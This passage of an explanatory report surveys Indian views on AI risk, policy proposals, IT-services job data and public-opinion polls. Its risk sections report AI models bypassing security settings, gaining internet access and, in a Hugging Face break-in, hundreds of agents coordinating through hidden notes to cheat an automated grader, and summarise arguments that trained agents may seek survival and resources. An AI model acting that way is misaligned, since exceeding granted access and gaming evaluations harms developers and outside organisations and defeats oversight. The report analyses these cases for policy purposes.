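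All this is a reason to read any proposed rules closely, but it is little evidence of whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning. It also can't explain why people who gave up their positions give the same warning. Ajit Balakrishnan, an internet entrepreneur, noticed this in May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely. In *A new fear of AI dawning?*, Balakrishnan wrote that it was as if Homi Bhabha, the founder of India's nuclear programme, had resigned in the 1950s to warn about atomic energy. Other people often complain about a new technology, he wrote, but he found it a mystery why one of its creators had raised the alarm.

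Balakrishnan then blamed the name. He argued that calling the field "artificial intelligence" caused panic by implying that its products could reason morally, and he suggested that the law might require everyone to say "machine learning" instead. But a different name would not have reduced Mythos's ability to find flaws in browsers.

A related objection is that nobody could enforce a slowdown. *Let's insist on full disclosure and consent for AI and algorithm use*, from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, compared a moratorium to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if neither had. It argued that with millions of competitors, the leaders would expect others to break the agreement and would break it first, and the work would go underground. Three years later, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge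 AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026) quoted a similar view that if the United States stopped, "maybe China will go ahead".

The worry about China is serious. The figure of millions is less convincing, because only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, and by September 2026 the heads of several were asking for a slowdown. Mithun MK proposes to address cheating by putting independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to their training systems. That might work if China agreed to it too. If it didn't, the danger would be no smaller and would be harder to avoid.

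### "Working exactly as designed"

Jaspreet Bindra, who runs AI & Beyond, which teaches people about AI, gave the most distinctively Indian of the four replies. "The risk is not AI going rogue," he told The Week, but "AI working exactly as designed" in environments not designed for it. He said India was adopting digital systems faster than most countries while its institutions and public understanding lagged behind. He added that few of the AI models India used had been built with the country in mind, so a small error could affect millions of people.

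"If you simply automate inefficiency, you amplify it," said Ritwik Batabyal, the technology chief of the IT services firm Mastek. Reddy made a similar point about weapons in 2017, when he wrote that autonomous weapons were a problem because they would not be smart enough, not because they would be smart.

India's record supports this reply better than the others. Telangana's Samagra Vedika software and Jharkhand's fingerprint checks both deprived poor families of rations. Neither system needed to be intelligent to do harm, and more capable AI won't by itself correct a misspelled record or reopen a closed office.

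Bindra's remedy is large-scale AI literacy, along with changes to education and public infrastructure for AI. His company sells AI literacy, so anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because of commercial interest has the same reason to discount Bindra's remedy, though commercial interest doesn't settle who is right.

The first half of Bindra's sentence is the weak part. It appeared in an article about Mythos, which had alarmed India's finance and IT ministers. The Week said Mythos had bypassed security settings and gained wider internet access in tests before its release. By September there were several confirmed cases of AI agents doing things nobody had asked them to do. India doesn't have to choose between the two risks, and the conditions Bindra described make both worse. A country with hurriedly built digital systems and few people who understand them is poorly prepared for both a faulty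 welfare algorithm and a powerful model that attacks its banks.

Balakrishnan's column had already mentioned the Indian disaster that best illustrates this. In December 1984, about 45 tonnes of poisonous gas escaped from the American company Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, killing some 15,000 people by his count. The chemical was dangerous anywhere, but poor safety procedures in an understaffed plant made it so deadly in Bhopal.

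## Indian arguments for taking catastrophic AI risk seriously

A small number of Indians argue that nobody yet knows how to keep a very advanced AI system under control, so even a country with excellent institutions would be in danger. The Bhopal disaster was different, because engineers in 1984 already knew how to safely store the gas that escaped.

### Paras Chopra's argument from human behaviour

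Paras Chopra founded Lossfunk, an AI research lab in Bengaluru. In late 2025 he read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the American researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and it changed his mind about the risk of human extinction from AI. He explained why in *Human behavior is an intuition-pump for AI risk*, a post on his blog, Inverted Passion.

Chopra begins by asking whether anyone can trace plausible steps from today's AI to extinction. In his view, people take nuclear war seriously as a threat to humanity because they can trace the steps from an escalating conflict to falling bombs to fallout that ruins the crops, but nobody can do the same for a particle accelerator creating a black hole. He thinks the book does trace plausible steps for AI.

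Chopra argues that a machine can pursue a goal whether or not it can "want" anything, which many people doubt. A thermostat, for example, keeps returning a room to a set temperature. Developers train an AI model by choosing a goal, such as winning at chess, and repeatedly adjusting the model to bring it closer to that goal. Nothing in this process ensures that a more intelligent system will have a wiser goal. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis, and their usual example is a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

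The danger comes from behaviours that help with almost any goal. Chopra imagines training an agent on the instruction "don't give up until you solve the damn problem". The agent will do better if it stays switched on, gains more resources and improves itself, so training may reinforce all three although nobody asked for them. He compares this with people who try to get rich without thinking about survival, even though evolution probably gave them that drive because resources kept their ancestors alive.

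Choosing a better goal may not help, because a model can learn a similar goal that differs from the intended one in new situations. Similarly, humans evolved a sex drive because sex led to children, but they later invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving.

Chopra argues that people show restraint mostly towards those who can retaliate. Early democracies gave the vote to landowning men and excluded women and slaves, and humans still exploit farm animals. He sees no reason to expect kindness from a machine that works 10,000 times faster than people and has drives of its own.

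Chopra's claim about kindness is the weakest part of his argument. He explains empathy as a way of gaining status, but many Jains refuse meat for the sake of animals that can never repay them. Still, he only needs to show that nobody can count on training to produce restraint, not that power always leads to cruelty.

Chopra is least sure about the drives for survival and resources. Evolution and AI training differ a great deal, and he accepts that dangerous drives might appear only in training runs far larger than companies can manage soon. He concludes that extinction is plausible but "in no way guaranteed", and declines to give a probability.

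### A pause instead of a ban

The book calls for an immediate and total ban on AI research, partly on the grounds that a takeover would come without warning. Chopra instead expects a series of increasingly independent systems before superintelligence, and thinks researchers can learn from each one. He therefore supports a temporary pause on training larger models while research into their behaviour speeds up.

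The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 mostly supports him. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) say it began when copies of an unreleased model kept trying to solve an impossible problem during training. The copies left notes for each other on an internal server and gained internet access within two weeks. In a later test, the developer ran about 1,200 agents, which sent each other over 70,000 messages. Roughly 700 of them worked together and broke into Hugging Face within about five days. They were trying to learn how an automated grader worked so that they could cheat it more convincingly.

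Agents pursuing a narrow task had acquired access that nobody gave them, much as Chopra's argument implies they would. The incident doesn't show that they had a lasting drive to survive. It did provide the kind of early warning he expected, but the developer needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to get a full picture, which made the warning much less useful.

Chopra has three doubts about a pause. Researchers might never solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, in which case a pause would leave the world with today's models forever. They might be unable to study a superintelligence without building one. And if only some companies stopped, the others would gain an advantage. He concedes that most proposals fall short without a worldwide, enforced ban. This is a serious problem for his position, because a pause that binds everyone differs from the ban he rejects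 mainly in that governments could lift it, and it needs almost the same inspectors and penalties.

### Nageswaran and Tripathi on small probabilities

V. Anantha Nageswaran, then India's chief economic adviser, had treated the subject as a question of risk management two years earlier. In May 2023 he and Aparajita Tripathi wrote that humans were survivors and would probably outlive the predicted AI doomsday, but the film *Oppenheimer* then made them reconsider the possibility of extinction.

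That August, Nageswaran and Tripathi (2023) argued in *Artificial vs human intelligence* that even an extremely unlikely catastrophe deserves serious attention if it is large enough. Risk managers multiply the size of a loss by its probability, so a one-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people counts as an expected loss of 800,000 lives.

The arithmetic is correct, but a government can't decide from it alone which catastrophes to prepare for, because anyone can imagine a disaster and give it a tiny probability. Chopra's test helps with that decision by giving more weight to a danger whose steps people can trace than to one that is merely conceivable.

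Nageswaran and Tripathi also wrote that whether AI exterminates civilisation will depend on how far "we allow such technology to enslave us". They had already expressed concern about decisions made without human conscience. Their view is more hopeful than Chopra's, since people can refuse to hand over decisions. It fits a welfare office choosing whether to trust its software better than it fits the Hugging Face break-in, where nobody decided to let the agents out, though people did decide to run them in an environment that couldn't contain them.

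The AI chapter in Nageswaran's January 2025 Economic Survey was about jobs, and the worry about extinction did not become a theme of his official work on AI.

### What India could legislate and propose

Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown prompted several Indians to argue that their government should help set the terms. On 18 September, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged the government to shape AI safety in a way that benefited India and set an example for other emerging economies. It argued that India could start immediately through legislation.

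Two days later, Ravindran and Joshi proposed independent checks on AI systems, tiered rules on access and mandatory incident reporting. Ravindran had led the committee behind the November 2025 guidelines, which had left incident reporting voluntary. He and Joshi still considered the guidelines thoughtful, but said India lacked experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect".

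IT ministry sources said the next day that companies already had a duty to report such incidents, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They may have meant CERT-In's rule that security breaches must be reported within six hours. That rule would help if an agent attacked an Indian bank, but it probably wouldn't make an American laboratory tell India about a near miss in its own tests. The planned AI law could try to close that gap.

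Other proposals depend on foreign governments. Mithun MK wants India to open talks with the United States and China on a limited agreement to slow frontier AI development, with a fixed review date. The argument rests on repeated failures that Mithun MK says are already happening, rather than on the risk of extinction. Mithun MK writes that no government should base policy on one researcher's worst-case forecast.

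Sundeep Waslekar, president of the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, had gone further in mid-2025. In Founding Fuel's *India’s AI Gambit*, he proposed that India lead a campaign for a global limit of 10²⁸ calculations to train any one model. The limit would last ten years at first and be reviewed every five. He called it an inverse of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it would restrain the few leaders and leave everyone else room to catch up.

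Waslekar's limit on training computation would leave Indian developers plenty of room. Sarvam 105B uses about 10 billion parameters at a time and trained on 12 trillion tokens. Under a common rule of thumb of six calculations per active parameter per token, its training took roughly 7 × 10²³ calculations, and the limit is about 14,000 times higher. But the limit is also well above what Waslekar expected GPT-5 to need, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face may well have come from a model below it. A limit on capability would address the danger more directly, though capability is harder to measure than computation.

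### Signatories and researchers

People from India were among those who signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but the government's endorsements matter more. India signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit and joined the Seoul ministerial statement in 2024, as Carnegie Endowment notes. The Bletchley Declaration says the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". India has therefore officially accepted that the danger is possible, although neither document obliges it to act.

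Few Indian researchers are prominent in this field. Ravindran works on AI governance at IIT Madras. Chopra planned projects at Lossfunk to test whether current agents seek resources or resist shutdown, and how they behave when their goals conflict.

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October 2026 that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The claim is too sweeping if tests of prejudice such as BharatBBQ count as safety benchmarks, but it is fairer for tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

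### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

In January 2025, the government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, planned as a central hub working with universities and other partners rather than as one large laboratory. *India's AI Safety Institute*, published by Tech Policy Press, had argued that such a body, the first in the Global South, could be a bridge between rich and developing countries.

The institute was still unfinished 21 months after the announcement. In October 2026, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said the mission had 13 projects on safe and trusted AI and would add more after the institute's "formal constitution", Business Standard reported. By comparison, the mission was supporting 237 projects with computing power, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. A week before Shrivastava spoke, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently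 get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world.

Most of the known projects have little to do with frontier dangers. Vajiram & Ravi's *Designing India's AI Safety Institute* lists work on machine unlearning, synthetic data, bias and privacy, and IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* also mentions deepfake detection. Machine unlearning is the most relevant to those dangers, because a method that removes personal data from a model might also remove its knowledge of how to produce a nerve agent. The other projects could protect many people from fraud or discrimination, but they wouldn't show whether an AI agent could escape a test environment.

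AI companies use filters to block requests that look like hacking, but these can also block someone defending a bank. The Wire's *Who Gets the Good AI Model* proposes that the institute treat the rate of such mistakes as a published, auditable figure. This would bring the institute closer to frontier models without requiring access to a developer's training systems. The piece also suggests reserving part of India's public computing power for defensive security research, so that CERT-In wouldn't have to depend on a foreign company's filter.

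### Can India influence frontier developers?

The main objection to these arguments is that India doesn't build frontier models, so it has little power over those who do. Events in September 2026 support this objection. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents, with further talks in November. Trump and leading technology companies also signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Shrivastava said afterwards that India and other countries should be part of the consultation, which implies they were not.

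Waslekar wants India to form a diplomatic group that includes Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and use it to engage the two leading powers, the United States and China. He thought both governments might be receptive, because neither wants a few corporations to have too much control. The two governments' September agreement suggests he was right that they would talk to each other, but they didn't need India to bring them together.

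India's market may give it more leverage. Dataquest's *India can export AI trust as a service* reports that a speaker from the Future of Life Institute pointed to Italy, which blocked ChatGPT in 2023. The speaker said OpenAI introduced new data controls within a week. It took almost four weeks, but users around the world got the controls. India has far more internet users than Italy, and its government could also attach safety conditions to what it buys. However, Italy could rely on a European data protection law and asked for fairly cheap changes. Slowing the development of a new model would cost a company much more, and the company might prefer to delay its launch in India.

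One argument is that India's talent could make it a global centre for testing AI. Indian IT firms already test software for foreign clients, and Voice&Data's *India summit shifts AI safety concerns from ethics to law* suggests that countries which invest early in auditing and verification could help shape global standards. Vatsa's complaint shows how much work remains. Experience testing conventional software, such as payroll systems, doesn't by itself qualify someone to judge whether an AI agent is hiding its goals.

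Outside testers also need access to the models. Amodei has said he hopes to work with India on testing the models for safety and security, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic seeks deeper AI cooperation with India*. But a company that invites testers can limit what they see. India could ask for more access by making it a condition of government contracts, but it would first need a working institute with staff who could use it.

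## What the evidence shows about AI and IT services jobs

India's IT services industry has software testing experience that might help the country become a centre for checking AI models, but AI now does more and more of the industry's testing. Hiring has slowed sharply since 2022, especially for new graduates, much as unions and students feared. But the slowdown began before AI could write much useful software, and the industry's total employment was still growing in the year to March 2026.

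### Billing by the hour

Under a "time and materials" contract, a client pays an agreed rate for each hour engineers work. Indian firms could offer low rates because their engineers earned much less than Western ones, according to Business Standard's *The great IT reset* (2026). Other contracts have a fixed price, but firms usually base it on how long they expect the work to take.

Suppose a firm bills a client for 100 engineers at $25 an hour. If each works 2,000 hours a year, the client pays $5 million. Each engineer costs the firm $18 an hour, including office space and managers, so the team costs $3.6 million and the firm makes $1.4 million. The client then demands the same work for 30% less, because AI has made coding faster. The firm's profit now depends on how many engineers it still needs:

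| | Engineers | Fee, $ million | Cost, $ million | Profit, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discount | 100 | 5.00 | 3.60 | 1.40 |
| Keeps the whole team | 100 | 3.50 | 3.60 | −0.10 |
| Cuts the team by 30% | 70 | 3.50 | 2.52 | 0.98 |
| Three engineers do the work of five | 60 | 3.50 | 2.16 | 1.34 |

The hourly rates are invented, and the table leaves out the cost of AI tools, but the discount is realistic. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reported that some clients were asking for 25% to 30% off before their contracts expired. It gave the example of three engineers doing work that used to take five.

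With a team of 60, the firm keeps almost all its profit but has to find other work for 40 people. At the new price and productivity, it would need to sell two-thirds more work to employ all 100 again. Anyone who expects AI to leave these jobs intact assumes that lower prices will lead clients to buy that much more software.

Firms with shorter contracts face price cuts sooner. If clients renew a fifth of a firm's contracts in a year at 30% off, the firm loses 6% of its revenue unless it finds new work. If they renew a third, it loses 10%. If a client uses AI to do the work in-house instead, the firm loses all the revenue from that work.

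### Prices, revenue and shares

In August 2026, Reuters published *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts as clients demand more* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026). The chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized firm, told the reporters that its clients wanted the same work for 25% to 30% less. Executives also said that customers were using AI to take some tasks in-house and that contracts were getting shorter.

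Clients increasingly want to pay for results instead of hours. HCLTech agreed to work for the German utility E.ON without payment for the first year, after which its fees would depend on efficiency gains and other results, according to two people familiar with the deal. TCS said about 80% of its contracts for finance, human resources and similar business services now tied payment to outcomes.

Outcome-based fees can protect a firm's profits without protecting jobs. If a client pays a set amount for every invoice TCS processes correctly, TCS keeps the savings when AI speeds up the work, but it no longer earns more by assigning more people.

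These contracts are still less common than the TCS figure suggests, because it covers only one part of the company's business. They bring in just 6–7% of revenue at Coforge, another mid-sized firm, and remain a small share across the industry, according to Business Standard's *As AI changes pricing, IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals* (2026). Mid-contract renegotiation isn't routine either. An analyst at research firm Gartner told Dhruvaraj that most of the clients asking for it were large ones with the means to measure AI's benefits.

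Revenue figures also suggest that steep discounts were not yet universal. Ishwarbharath B and colleagues reported that revenue at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by 1% to 3% in April to June 2026. If most of their clients had won 30% discounts, the four companies would have needed much more new work to grow at all. TCS's chief executive said new work had so far made up for what was lost to AI.

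Two mid-sized firms grew in the same quarter, Persistent by 16% and Coforge by a third. A large workforce used to help a firm win contracts, but it matters less when AI does more of the work. Both firms also specialise in AI, data, cloud computing and engineering, where demand is stronger, according to Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026). Their growth shows that clients are still willing to spend, but it does not show that smaller firms will replace the jobs lost at larger ones.

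Growth figures also depend on the currency. The ten largest listed firms grew by about 8% in rupees in the year to March 2026 but only 3.6% in dollars. They earn mostly in foreign currencies and pay most of their staff in rupees, so a weak rupee raises their profits. HCLTech's profit rose by 20.3% in April to June while its workforce shrank by 3,292, according to ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026). The exchange rate could account for part of that increase, which might otherwise look like the result of replacing people with AI.

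By August the Nifty IT index, which tracks ten Indian IT companies, had fallen by a fifth since the start of the year, and the companies had lost a combined $73 billion in market value. Share prices reflect expected earnings rather than expected employment, so a firm that learned to do the same work with half its staff might become more valuable.

### Why the headcounts disagree

India's five largest IT firms (TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra) added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). In the same week as that article, Mathrubhumi reported a 3% fall in headcount, citing the staffing firm Xpheno. In December, Business Today's *Tech layoffs in India in 2026* (2026) put Indian tech job cuts for the year at over 18,000.

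All three can be right, because they cover different people and count different things:

| Figure | Who it covers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 16,055 more | All staff of the five largest Indian firms | People who joined minus people who left |
| 3% fewer | IT and engineering staff at leading tech companies | Number of employees |
| Over 18,000 cut | Tech employers in India, many of them foreign | Layoffs only |

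A company can add business process staff while cutting engineers, so its total headcount can rise while Xpheno's figure falls. A second 3% figure comes from the head of TeamLease Digital, another staffing firm, who told Business Standard that IT hiring had declined by that much. Headcount can still grow when hiring falls, for example if a company hires 97 people instead of 100 and only 80 leave.

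The layoffs were largely at foreign companies, including Oracle, Amazon, Nokia, Qualcomm and PayPal. Oracle cut about 12,000 Indian jobs in March, and a second round reportedly affected up to 3,000 more, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Reshuffle* (2026). If the total includes both rounds, Oracle accounts for most of it. Oracle mainly sells its own software and doesn't bill clients for large Indian teams, so its cuts are weak evidence about the outsourcing business.

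The 16,055 is less encouraging than it looks, because most of the improvement in the five-firm total comes from the end of the cuts at TCS. In July to September 2025, TCS shrank by 19,755 people while the other four firms together grew by 18,149, according to figures in The Hans India's *Indian IT firms continue to hire despite AI-led automation*. A year later TCS was growing again, but the others had slowed. Infosys added 4,480 people in the quarter, down from 8,203, and Tech Mahindra added 1,928, down from 4,197. Wipro's headcount fell sharply, after growing by 2,260 a year earlier.

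The half-year increase is also small for companies with more than a million employees, at most 1.6% of the workforce. A consultant quoted in the same article puts it even lower, at 11,000 to 12,000. Headcount also includes employees gained through acquisitions, and Visit in Rajasthan's *Tech wreck* notes that without them, some firms' numbers would have been flat or falling.

Even the TCS cuts are hard to measure. The company announced 12,261 layoffs, but its workforce fell by 25,816 in the nine months to December 2025, People Matters reported. The larger number also includes people who resigned or retired and were not replaced. An unfilled vacancy matters as much as a layoff to a graduate looking for work, but unions can't complain to the labour ministry on behalf of people who were never hired.

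India's five biggest IT firms shed 6,981 people in the year to March 2026, according to Visit in Rajasthan's *Top five IT firms shed nearly 7k jobs in FY26*. Nasscom counted 135,000 more jobs across the industry over the same period, so other employers must have added about 142,000. The industry's gain was well below the 445,000 jobs it added in the year to March 2022, and its annual intake of new graduates has dropped from about 380,000 at the peak to 180,000.

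### Causes other than AI

Part of that drop is a correction after the pandemic, when demand for digital services boomed and TCS alone took on more than 100,000 graduates in the year to March 2022. ICRA, a credit rating agency, found that the workforces of the five largest firms then shrank for seven quarters in a row, ending with April to June 2024. The decline began in late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before Indian firms could have replaced many engineers with it.

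Over-hiring during the boom is a weaker explanation for what has happened since. After the boom, TCS settled at hiring 40,000 to 44,000 graduates a year, but for the year to March 2027 it made only about 25,000 offers, according to the consultancy UnearthInsight. This drop came four years after the boom, when hiring was already at an ordinary level.

Weak demand is another cause. Wars and economic uncertainty have made clients postpone optional projects, which used to provide much of the industry's growth. *US IT Jobs Fall To Lowest Level Since 2015* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the United States, the industry's main market, lost 120,000 information technology jobs in the year to September 2026. AI also affects demand, because some clients no longer know what software work should cost and so hesitate to buy it. *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that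 the rating agency Crisil blames both weak demand and AI for the industry's slow growth, and expects that mass recruitment won't return even if revenue growth again exceeds 10% a year.

India's software services exports are still growing. They rose by 12.8% to $203.7 billion in the year to March 2026, according to central bank data cited in Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). The ten largest listed firms' sales were equivalent to 45.8% of those exports, the lowest share in 20 years. The comparison is loose because the firms' sales include work by subsidiaries abroad, but the trend is clear. The share peaked at 71.9% in the year to March 2018, so the decline began years before generative AI.

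Much of the business has probably gone to global capability centres, the offices that multinational companies run in India to do their own software and back-office work. When an American bank moves a project from Infosys to its own centre in Hyderabad, Infosys loses revenue but India may keep the jobs. Multibagg AI, an investment site, cites Nasscom in attributing most of the industry's recent job growth to these centres. It also reports that job openings at the centres fell by 21% in one month in spring 2026, so they may not be a dependable substitute.

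Apart from AI, the best explanation for the big firms' slow growth is that companies are bringing work in-house. The two explanations are starting to overlap, because a company can more easily bring work in-house if AI lets a small team handle it.

American visa policy seems to matter less. The Week's *India's active tech talent demand hits 28-month low in June* (2026) linked a slump in job openings to conditions in the United States, including changes to the H-1B visa for skilled workers. More Indian professionals may return home and compete for the same jobs. Tougher rules have also led firms to hire more subcontractors in America, which raises their costs and leaves those workers out of their headcount. But visa limits don't easily explain why TCS would want fewer graduates in Chennai or Pune, since a firm that can't send engineers to America has, if anything, more reason to do the work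 in India.

### Studies that try to isolate AI

The largest survey on the subject comes from the Delhi think tank ICRIER, which developed the idea with OpenAI and had its support. Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Jobs*, questioned 651 people at IT firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 65% said their organisation was hiring less since it adopted AI, and 24% said it was hiring more. Junior staff were worst affected:

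| Change in jobs over two years | Fewer | Same | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry level | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| Mid-level | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Senior | 14% | 82% | 4% |

The survey recorded whether numbers rose or fell, not by how much, and it gave a firm with 50 employees the same weight as an office of a large company like TCS. It also relied on managers to judge what AI had caused. A manager who hired less because the firm was losing business might still blame AI, since that sounds better.

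Mishra and colleagues find no sign of mass job losses and conclude that AI mostly helps skilled workers. Their main evidence is that demand grew fastest for the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers and statisticians. They acknowledge that companies may simply be using AI where demand is already rising. Broad job titles also hide differences between jobs, because "software developer" includes both a graduate writing routine code and a specialist building AI agents. In the same survey, entry-level programming was the third most common answer when people named the work AI was making redundant.

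They also cite India's official labour force survey, in which employment in computer programming and consultancy rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24. These figures do little to settle the question because they end before capable AI agents existed and the increase of 1.4 million seems too large. Two years at the industry's boom-time pace would have added only 890,000 jobs, so the survey must use a different definition of the industry or be imprecise for a group this small.

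Comparing firms is a better way to isolate AI's effect. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) covers 13 listed Indian firms from 2010 to 2025 and scores each by how much of its work a language model could do. If AI was slowing hiring, hiring should have slowed most after 2022 at the firms with the highest scores. Events such as a recession affect every firm, so they should largely cancel out in the comparison.

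The raw figures fit that pattern. Annual workforce growth fell from 8.3% to 3.1% at the more exposed firms, but stayed near 7.7% at the less exposed firms, which do engineering research. However, the statistical estimate using all the data is close to zero and imprecise. A clear effect appears only in the more reliable data, where a typical step up in exposure is associated with workforce growth that is about four percentage points slower.

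With 13 firms, one or two can change the result. The method would also mislead if the exposed firms differed in other ways, for example if they had over-hired more during the pandemic or lost more work to clients' own centres. Because the data stop in 2025, they miss most of the period when coding agents became good enough to do an engineer's work. The study provides some evidence that AI was already slowing hiring, but it doesn't show how much AI has slowed it since.

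The timing suggests that AI is now helping to prolong a hiring slump it did not start. Over-hiring and the shift to clients' own centres can explain most of what happened before 2025, but not why clients now ask for 30% discounts and name AI as the reason. Still, revenue and jobs remain linked. The top five firms' workforce grew by up to 1.6% in the half-year to September 2026, at least as fast as the biggest firms' revenue.

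### Shrinking and growing roles

There is more agreement about which jobs are at risk. In the ICRIER survey, respondents most often named data entry and clerical work, followed by manual software testing and basic programming. Some also named customer support and routine IT operations. TeamLease Digital sees the most layoffs among people with five to 12 years' experience who maintain applications, test software by hand, support computer systems or staff help desks. AI agents can already reset passwords and sort help requests with little supervision.

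This seems to conflict with ICRIER's finding that mid-level jobs are growing, but companies probably want experienced people with different skills. TeamLease says demand for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering roles is growing by about 16% a year, but warns that people losing their jobs may not be qualified for these roles. A manual tester with ten years' experience can't become a security specialist by taking a short course, and still expects a higher salary than a graduate who might learn faster.

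IT services firms are still hiring graduates, though far fewer than in 2022. Graduates made up 60–65% of the net increase in staff at the top five firms in the half-year to September 2026, according to UnearthInsight. Infosys took on 8,000 and was aiming for 20,000 over the full year. Junior engineers are cheap, which matters more when clients demand discounts.

One new role is the forward-deployed engineer, who works inside a client's business to adapt AI to its data and procedures. Webindia123's *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms* (2026) reports that the brokerage Systematix expects this role to create demand for Indian firms. But AI companies have entered the same market. Anthropic has backed a business that installs its Claude models for mid-sized companies.

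### Data that would show AI's share

Companies could make the existing figures far more useful by separately reporting recruits, resignations, layoffs, acquired staff and subcontractors, broken down by role and experience. Foreign firms' Indian centres would need to report the same figures for researchers to distinguish between jobs that had moved and jobs that had disappeared.

Household surveys can help with this, because they still count an engineer who leaves TCS for a bank's own centre. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the official labour survey to map job growth from 2018 to 2025 by occupation and exposure to AI. A larger sample of IT workers would make this approach more precise, but it wouldn't show why a particular job disappeared.

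The most direct evidence would come from the firms' own billing records. Large firms rarely give every team a new AI tool at once, so researchers could compare the hours billed by teams that got it early with those billed by similar teams still waiting. A recession or a visa rule would affect both groups. Researchers could then check whether the engineers no longer needed moved to other projects or left. The firms already record the hours, but they have a strong reason to keep the results private, because a client who learned that its project now takes 40% fewer hours would ask for the money saved.

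## What surveys show about Indian public attitudes

In national polls, Indians appear calmer about AI than the layoffs in IT services might suggest, but less optimistic than the country's ministers and company founders. Many people have no view. In spring 2026, 39% of Indian adults said they had heard or read nothing about AI.

### Pew's national surveys

The best evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation. Its interviewers spoke face to face with 3,545 adults in India between 7 February and 21 April 2025, in 12 languages including Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and English (*Country-Specific Methodology*, 2025). Pew sampled 350 villages and urban wards and used a computer to pick adults at random within households. It left out five north-eastern states, two island territories and places that bad weather or insecurity made inaccessible. The margin of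 error was 2.9 percentage points.

Pew surveyed India again in 2026, as part of a study of 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May (Business Standard, *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries*, 2026). The Indian interviews were again face to face (Gubbala and Miner, *Methodology*, 2026).

Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) gives the exact wording of the 2025 questions. Interviewers first explained that AI is "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech. They asked whether people had heard or read "a lot, a little, or nothing at all" about it, and then how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel". The 2026 survey also asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years. The table compares India with the median, the middle figure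 among all the countries surveyed (25 in 2025 and 37 in 2026, counting the United States):

| Answer | Year | India | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard a lot about AI | 2026 | 13% | 31% |
| Heard nothing at all | 2026 | 39% | 21% |
| More excited than concerned | 2025 | 16% | 16% |
| More concerned than excited | 2025 | 19% | 34% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 2025 | 39% | 42% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | 2026 | 29% | 46% |
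| AI will mean more jobs | 2026 | 21% | 9% |
| Not sure about jobs | 2026 | 35% | 25% |
| Trust own country to regulate AI | 2025 | 89% | 55% |

Indians were no more likely than people elsewhere to be mainly excited, but they were much less likely to be mainly concerned, partly because 26% gave no answer. Among those who answered, 22% were mainly excited and 26% mainly concerned, a difference that could be due to chance. Opinion doesn't seem to have shifted towards excitement since then. In the 2026 survey, Israel was the only country where the mainly excited outnumbered the mainly concerned, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

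Indians were more hopeful about AI's effect on jobs than people in most countries, though more of them expected AI to reduce jobs than to create them. Unsure answers and non-responses explain only part of the difference between countries. Among Indians who gave an opinion, about 47% expected fewer jobs and 34% expected more, compared with roughly 68% and 13% when the international medians are recalculated the same way.

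Business Standard reported that 23% of respondents thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, 12% thought it would narrow the gap, and 39% didn't know.

The share of Indians who had heard at least a little about AI was 46% in 2025 and 42% in 2026, although *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported growing awareness across the survey as a whole. The Indian change is close to the margin of error, so it probably doesn't reflect a real decline. Comparisons over longer periods are riskier. Pew Research Center (2026) warns that some of its Indian data from 2023 can't be compared directly with the new survey, because the share of people who answered "don't know" or gave no answer was so different.

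### What people meant by trust

In India, 89% of adults trusted their country to regulate AI, the highest share in any of the 25 countries, and 71% had "a lot" of trust. But only 46% said they had heard anything about AI, so at least 43% trusted India to regulate it without reporting that they had heard of it. This makes it doubtful that the 89% figure shows approval of the government's AI policy.

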